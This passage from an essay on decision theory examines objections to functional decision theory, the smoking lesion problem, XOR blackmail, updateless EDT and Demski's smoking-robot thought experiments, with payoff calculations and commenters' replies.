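MacAskill next objects that FDT draws a sharp line through a gradual series of cases. In his first case, a physical process like the lesion tends to make people take one box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. In the second case, the process affects the money only through another person, who examines the process, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts money in the opaque box for that reason. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends taking one box, and he finds it arbitrary that adding this person should matter so much. He then imagines intermediate cases, such as a person who only partly understands what they are doing, or a process that becomes increasingly like a predictor. Somewhere in this series, a tiny physical change would have to reverse FDT's recommendation.

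The MIRI employee thinks MacAskill has the wrong graph, because the process is upstream of the agent's decision whether or not anyone examines it, so an FDT agent should take both boxes in each case. Heighn, another defender of FDT, also says in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that MacAskill is wrong about the theory here. They are right if the person only checks whether the process is present, as a doctor might test for a gene. But if the person works out what the process will lead the agent to decide, he may have to reproduce her reasoning, which would make him a predictor in FDT's sense. MacAskill's description fits both possibilities, so FDT has no determinate answer to the case as MacAskill describes it.

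Others replied that good decision rules often switch suddenly. If one hotel's price slowly rises past another's, a sensible traveller changes hotels at some point. This comparison works if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees. Suppose that changing D from "two boxes" to "one box" raises the probability that the opaque box is full by *d*. The agent should take one box if *d* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, that is, if *d* is more than 0.1 percentage points. At that threshold the two options are equally good, so a small change can decide between them.

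The comparison with hotel prices fails if a process either computes the agent's function or doesn't, with nothing in between. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a tiny physical change could then turn taking one box from a loss of $1,000 into an expected gain of $979,000, and hotel prices don't jump like that. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect representation weakens the link, which suggests that they accept that this is a matter of degree, but they don't say how to measure the degree.

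MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether the two run the same algorithm seems to depend on what the minus sign means in the foreign country. One reply is that a simple translation turns each machine's outputs into the other's, and that an agent should use whichever translation is relevant to her problem. For example, a simulation of her still makes a choice if it outputs that choice in French.

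That deals with the calculators, but MacAskill also has a broader objection. On most accounts of computation, he says, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, depending on how one maps its states to computational ones, so some part of the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm. By the same reasoning, so might a lesion. If any mapping were good enough, Fiona's cancer could depend on her decision function, and FDT's reason for recommending smoking would no longer hold. Demski agrees that a successful account must exclude such mappings and calls this one of the main obstacles to finding one. He also notes that CDT takes a structure for granted too, since someone has to supply its causal graph. That is fair, but people have much more practice finding out what causes cancer than what computes their decision function.

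### A father who reasons alike

Schwarz describes a case where the agent's situation depends on his decision function even though nobody predicts him. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, the man might well never have been born, and he would rather live miserably than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. A CDT agent in his place would stay childless and have a much better life.

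A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the story is inconsistent if father and son must choose alike, because every earlier ancestor would have had to make the same miserable choice for the same reason. Schwarz replied that he never meant the connection to be certain. Heighn complains that the case is unfair to FDT. Heighn's opponent responds in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that people who follow CDT in such situations are better off.

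FDT gives a determinate answer here because Schwarz specifies that the father used the same theory on the same problem. The father matters to the decision only because he ran the same function as the son. Like the lesion, he is a past cause of the agent's circumstances, and he didn't need to predict anything, so FDT doesn't simply separate predictors from everything else. Yudkowsky's precommitment test can't justify treating the father as relevant, since no resolution the son makes could have affected him. Anyone who accepted FDT because of that test would need a further argument that the son should have children.

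### A correlation without exceptions

In online forums, some people who take one box in Newcomb's problem have argued that any sensible theory must also tell the agent not to smoke. The predictor bases his prediction on the earlier state of the agent's brain, so they argue that if a different choice would have meant a different prediction, it would also have meant a different brain beforehand. By the same reasoning, refraining from smoking could have meant a brain without the lesion.

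A stronger version of the argument makes the correlation perfect. Everyone who chooses to smoke has the lesion, nobody who refrains has it, and both groups deliberate in the ordinary way. A smoker can then say that if she had refrained, she would not have had the lesion. This sounds much like a two-boxer saying that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it.

The strength of the correlation doesn't by itself affect an FDT agent's choice. Fiona's model already contains a perfect correlation between the lesion and smoking, because agents smoke if and only if they like smoking. Even if the lesion always caused cancer and nothing else ever did, smoking would still be worth p × $1,000 more than refraining. The lesion explains her preferences, which explain her choice, but her choice doesn't explain the lesion. As long as the correlation arises in this way, FDT gives a determinate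 answer, which is to smoke.

The forum argument is stronger if the correlation has to hold however people reason. Suppose that carriers and non-carriers have the same beliefs and desires and all follow FDT. They then run the same function, so either they all smoke or they all refrain. To keep the correlation perfect, everyone must have the lesion if the function outputs "smoke", and no one can have it if the function outputs "refrain". This might be an extraordinary coincidence, which an FDT agent should ignore. Or something might be giving people lesions according to the function's output, in which case it is acting as a predictor and the agent should refrain. The case as described allows either explanation, so FDT doesn't settle what the agent should do.

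### A lesion in the decision procedure

The lesion could affect how people decide rather than what they want. If it determines which decision function a person runs, as the gene does in Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case, FDT still recommends smoking to anyone who would enjoy it, for the same reason that TDT recommends chewing gum.

A more disruptive lesion might interfere with the reasoning, so that someone who tries to follow FDT reaches for a cigarette whatever the result of her calculation. One commenter on MacAskill's essay argues that it makes no sense to ask what FDT would do with such a lesion, because a procedure with a built-in disposition to smoke is not FDT. This is correct about the damaged procedure, but FDT still applies to her choices when the lesion doesn't interfere. Smoking then gains her $1,000 and has no effect on the cancer. But someone who fears that she has this lesion also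 wants to know whether she can trust her calculation. She can't learn this from the FDT formula, because it assumes that she has carried it out correctly.

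## Whether the problem is well posed, and what updateless agents do

### Where the correlation comes from

The statistics in the smoking lesion problem must come from people who have already decided whether to smoke. Suppose they all followed EDT. On the usual account, an EDT agent refrains, so nobody in this population smokes, with or without the lesion. The population therefore can't produce the correlation between smoking and the lesion that the argument against EDT relies on. Without that correlation, smoking is no evidence of a lesion, and EDT gives no reason to refrain.

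Yudkowsky and Soares accept this argument, although the problem makes their theory look good. They call the problem "badly confused", say they discuss it only because of its historical significance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it. Demski (2017), in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, calls it ill-posed for the same reason.

The obvious reply is that the statistics may come from people who follow other theories, as they do in Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case. A lone EDT agent could read accurate figures about these people and refrain from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she would refrain only if she didn't know that the others decide differently from her. If she knew, she would have reason to doubt that her smoking was evidence of the lesion, as theirs was. Demski argues similarly in the comments on his post that an EDT agent wouldn't wag a dog's tail to make the dog happy, because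 she conditions on wagging the tail herself, which has no particular connection with happy dogs.

I think the reply still saves something.

The agent may be unsure how far her reasoning differs from other people's, and even a very weak correlation is enough to make her refrain from smoking. So the problem is coherent for one agent with this uncertainty, though it can't describe a whole population of agents like her. Whether that is enough depends on which situations we should use to judge a decision theory. Demski observes that some philosophers fault a theory for bad advice even in situations its followers could never be in. He would give EDT credit for making such situations impossible.

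FDT has a similar difficulty with Levinstein and Soares's Murder Lesion case, in which an agent must decide whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. One in ten of the others shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and holding fire 0. An FDT agent can't apply these rates to herself, because a lesion can't alter the output of a fixed function. Levinstein and Soares therefore call the case underspecified unless it states how the lesion and FDT together produce the act. In their version, some people shoot or hold fire automatically, and the rest do what FDT recommends. The lesion is no more common among the rest than in the whole population, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends it.

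### XOR blackmail and updateless EDT

Critics of EDT have looked for cases without these faults. In XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein devised, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true (XOR is the logical term for this):

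- The house has no termites, and she will pay.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

Once the letter arrives, the house must be free of termites if the homeowner pays and must have them if she refuses. An EDT agent therefore compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 and pays, although paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. Levinstein and Soares prefer this case to the smoking lesion because the homeowner can know her own desires. The tickle defence doesn't help here, since an EDT agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge.

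CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. A CDT agent with termites thinks the letter would still have come, which would make the predictor wrong. An FDT agent with termites thinks the letter would not have come and the termites would still be there.

Demski answers that EDT can avoid the mistake by choosing earlier. He calls an agent "updateless" if she applies a decision theory once, as soon as she exists, to choose a policy for every situation she might meet. If that theory is EDT, she follows updateless EDT, and likewise for CDT. Suppose the homeowner thinks, before any letter arrives, that there is a 1% chance of termites. If her policy is to pay, the letter comes whenever the house is free of termites, so she expects to lose $10,000 from termites and $990 from blackmail. If her policy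 is to refuse, she expects to lose only the $10,000. Her policy is no evidence about termites at this stage, so updateless EDT refuses.

Wei Dai's original updateless decision theory (UDT), from 2009, differs from both of Demski's versions. It used a "mathematical intuition module" to work out what would follow from the agent's choice, by some kind of logical counterfactual. Until someone specifies how that module works, a result about updateless EDT doesn't automatically hold for Dai's theory.

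A newer case against EDT doesn't involve a predictor. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) imagine that captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture John if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, but he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

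John now sees red. If he doesn't pay, he is 90% confident of tails. If he pays, his confidence is somewhere between 50% and 90%, because either a green light came first, which makes tails 50% likely, or both lights are red, which makes it 90% likely. EDT therefore recommends paying for better news about a coin that has already landed. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that these figures depend on a disputed view of how to reason when you don't know the time. The case also has the same weakness as XOR blackmail. Before the first light, a policy of paying is no evidence about a fair coin and only costs money, so an updateless EDT agent would not adopt it.

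### The smoking robots

Demski therefore wanted a version of the lesion problem that EDT agents could actually face and that choosing early would not solve. He imagines equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, while the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether they smoke or not, and spares the rest.

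| | Hunter destroys it | Hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

The robots know all this, but they can't see the list and don't know their own type. One module in each robot holds its beliefs, and another combines those beliefs with its utility function to rank the options. The first module can't observe the second, so a robot can learn what it wants only from what it does, which rules out the tickle defence.

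Suppose that every robot follows EDT but also smokes at a tiny rate *e* just to explore. The other robots have no reason to smoke beyond that. If smoke-lovers also smoked only at rate *e*, smoking would be no evidence of anything, and they would all want the extra 10. If they all smoked, smoking would almost prove that a robot was on the list, and they would stop. They settle at a rate where both options are equally good. Abstaining is worth about −50, because nearly all robots abstain and half of them are on the list. Smoking is worth the same if 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers, which happens when smoke-lovers smoke at a rate of 1.5*e*:

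P(smoke-lover | smoke) = 1.5e / (1.5e + e) = 0.6

Smoke: 10 − 100 × 0.6 = −50

A commenter derived the general formula and checked it with a simulation. The rates stay tiny unless more than 90% of the robots are smoke-lovers. At 95%, smoke-lovers would smoke about 53% of the time.

A CDT smoke-lover doesn't treat smoking as evidence, so its chance of being on the list is 50% either way:

- Smoke: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40
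- Abstain: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

It smokes, whereas nearly all the EDT smoke-lovers abstain and the hunter destroys them anyway. This answers the incoherence argument, because the EDT robots produce the correlation themselves. It also shows how weak such a correlation could be in the original problem. If half the population had the lesion, nobody could observe their own desires, and everyone followed EDT, carriers would smoke only about 0.4% more often than non-carriers.

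### Choosing a policy in advance

Updateless EDT resists the blackmailer because it evaluates the choice from a time before the letter. This doesn't help the robots, who receive no letter. Smoking is bad news for a robot because of what it reveals about the robot's utility function. The robot has had that utility function from the start, and it also influences which policy the robot chooses, so a policy of smoking is bad news too. Demski concludes that evaluating the choice from a starting point with even less knowledge would not help, and that this case seems to require CDT.

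One commenter proposed giving policies access to the robot's own utility estimates. Both types could then turn themselves into CDT agents with this access, and the smoke-lovers would smoke. Demski replied that the other robots would not want to switch. Such a robot values smoking at −1 and thinks it has a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, in which case its successor would smoke. It therefore expects to lose half a point by switching. It would prefer to write a dislike of smoking into its successor directly, but this would be evidence about its type, and Demski expected that to cancel any reason to switch. The commenter agreed. If only smoke-lovers want the new policy, choosing it is bad news in the same way as smoking.

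Demski admitted that these robots are badly designed. Another commenter argued that updateless EDT and updateless CDT are the same for any agent that can observe its internal state just before deciding. Demski found this plausible but not obvious, because nobody has a good account of causal graphs for logical facts.

The same commenter tried to separate EDT from CDT with a better-designed agent. It can attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, or first pay 10 to learn whether the chance of success is 1% or 99%. Paying first has an expected value of 34.5, while attempting the mission blind has an expected value of −450. The commenter argued that an EDT agent who usually paid would take its own attempt as a sign that the chance was 99%, and so would sometimes skip the payment. Demski answered that the agent also knows that it hasn't paid, and conditions on that. The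 commenter conceded that the example mainly showed how bad a design has to be before the two theories differ.

### Reversed payoffs

Johannes Treutlein, commenting on Demski's post, used the same ignorance to argue against CDT. In his version, robots don't mind destruction. A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking, but if it survives it becomes very ill and loses 100. The other robots value smoking at −100, and abstaining is worth 0 to everyone. The hunter still destroys all the smoke-lovers, so each of them would gain 10 by smoking.

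A CDT smoke-lover gives itself a 50% chance of surviving, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that no other kind of robot would have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes it is almost certainly on the list. It values smoking at about +10 and smokes. If the first case counts against EDT because smoke-lovers miss out on 10 points, this one seems to count against CDT.

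Another commenter defended CDT with a story that has nearly the same payoffs. In a kingdom of good and evil people, nobody knows for certain which kind they are. A magic sword leads a good person to heroic deeds, worth 10, but gives an evil person a lifelong itch, worth −100. If most people are evil, it seems foolish to pick up the sword. A good person might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding it and infer that she is good, but the problem excludes this kind of evidence.

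The story is a persuasive account of an agent who has not begun to decide. But she also knows that no evil person would choose the sword, so if her reasoning leads her to choose it, she must be good. Under CDT, she cannot use this inference.

Treutlein blames a mismatch in the robots' calculations. A smoke-lover allows for the possibility that it is the other type, but still values the outcomes in that case as a smoke-lover would. If robots valued each outcome with the utility function they would have in it, both types would do the same calculation and make the same choice, so the choice would not be evidence of a robot's type. In Demski's case, smoking would be worth −45.5 and abstaining −50 to every robot. EDT and CDT would agree on smoking, though half the robots would not enjoy it.

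### What FDT does with the robots

Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss the robots, but we can use their graph for Fiona to calculate an answer. Let L be the output of the smoke-lovers' decision function, and assume the other robots abstain. As with Fiona and the lesion, changing L makes a difference only if the robot is a smoke-lover.

| | L is "smoke" | L is "abstain" |
|---|---|---|
| Demski's payoffs | 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 0 = −45 | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50 |
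| Treutlein's payoffs | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0 |

An FDT smoke-lover therefore smokes in both cases, which neither an EDT nor a CDT smoke-lover does. But this may rely on information the robot is meant to lack. Its beliefs contain nothing new, since it still assigns a 50% probability to being a smoke-lover, but it has to know to vary the output of L, which only smoke-lovers run, and not that of the other function. Fiona can't observe her utility function either, but it determines which variable she changes. Demski also lets the robots' decision modules use their utility functions, so his rules don't clearly forbid this.

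But the result depends on that assumption. If a robot could only vary the output of whichever function it runs, it would have to change both functions together. It would then value smoking at −40 in both cases, just as a CDT robot does, and would abstain with Treutlein's payoffs. A CDT robot that could use the fact that it was reasoning as a smoke-lover would smoke in both cases. FDT's advantage here comes from the facts about itself that it lets the robot use, not from subjunctive dependence on a predictor, because the hunter isn't predicting anyone.

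### Later positions

Demski wanted a rule that considers what an act reveals about the agent's goals without treating the act as a way of changing them. He first suggested updating on each act and then asking how much better that act is than the alternative. Treutlein showed that this fails with his own payoffs, because abstaining is better by at least 40 after updating on abstaining, while smoking is better by only 10 after updating on smoking.

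In October 2017, Demski proposed that an act is acceptable if it is still the best intervention once the agent takes into account that she chose it. Under this rule, smoke-lovers smoke in Demski's own case. In Treutlein's case, the rule permits either option, because a robot that expects to smoke knows it is on the list, while one that expects to abstain remains unsure and finds smoking too risky. Demski had no satisfactory way to choose between such solutions, and he later noticed that some problems have no solution of this kind. He has also said that one could take the robots as an argument against building agents this way rather than against EDT.

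In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) objects to judging theories by whether they give the intuitive answer in such cases. He shares the strong intuition that one should smoke, but thinks it needs a reason, such as the idea that decisions aren't about managing the news. He also feels that he should cooperate with an exact copy of himself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and his reason for that sounds rather like managing the news. FDT removes the conflict by treating him as an algorithm. He doubts that he is one, and won't accept the idea merely because it gives the answers he wants. He says he may end up accepting news management if the independent case for EDT is strong enough.

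DiGiovanni cites Demski's post as an example of the approach he rejects. This is only partly fair, because Demski also says he wants to find out why anyone should want causal reasoning. DiGiovanni allows that intuitions about cases can help people discover reasons, and the two sets of payoffs are good examples. Under Demski's payoffs, it seems wrong to abstain just to avoid learning what you are, while under Treutlein's, it seems wrong to ignore what you would learn from your choice.
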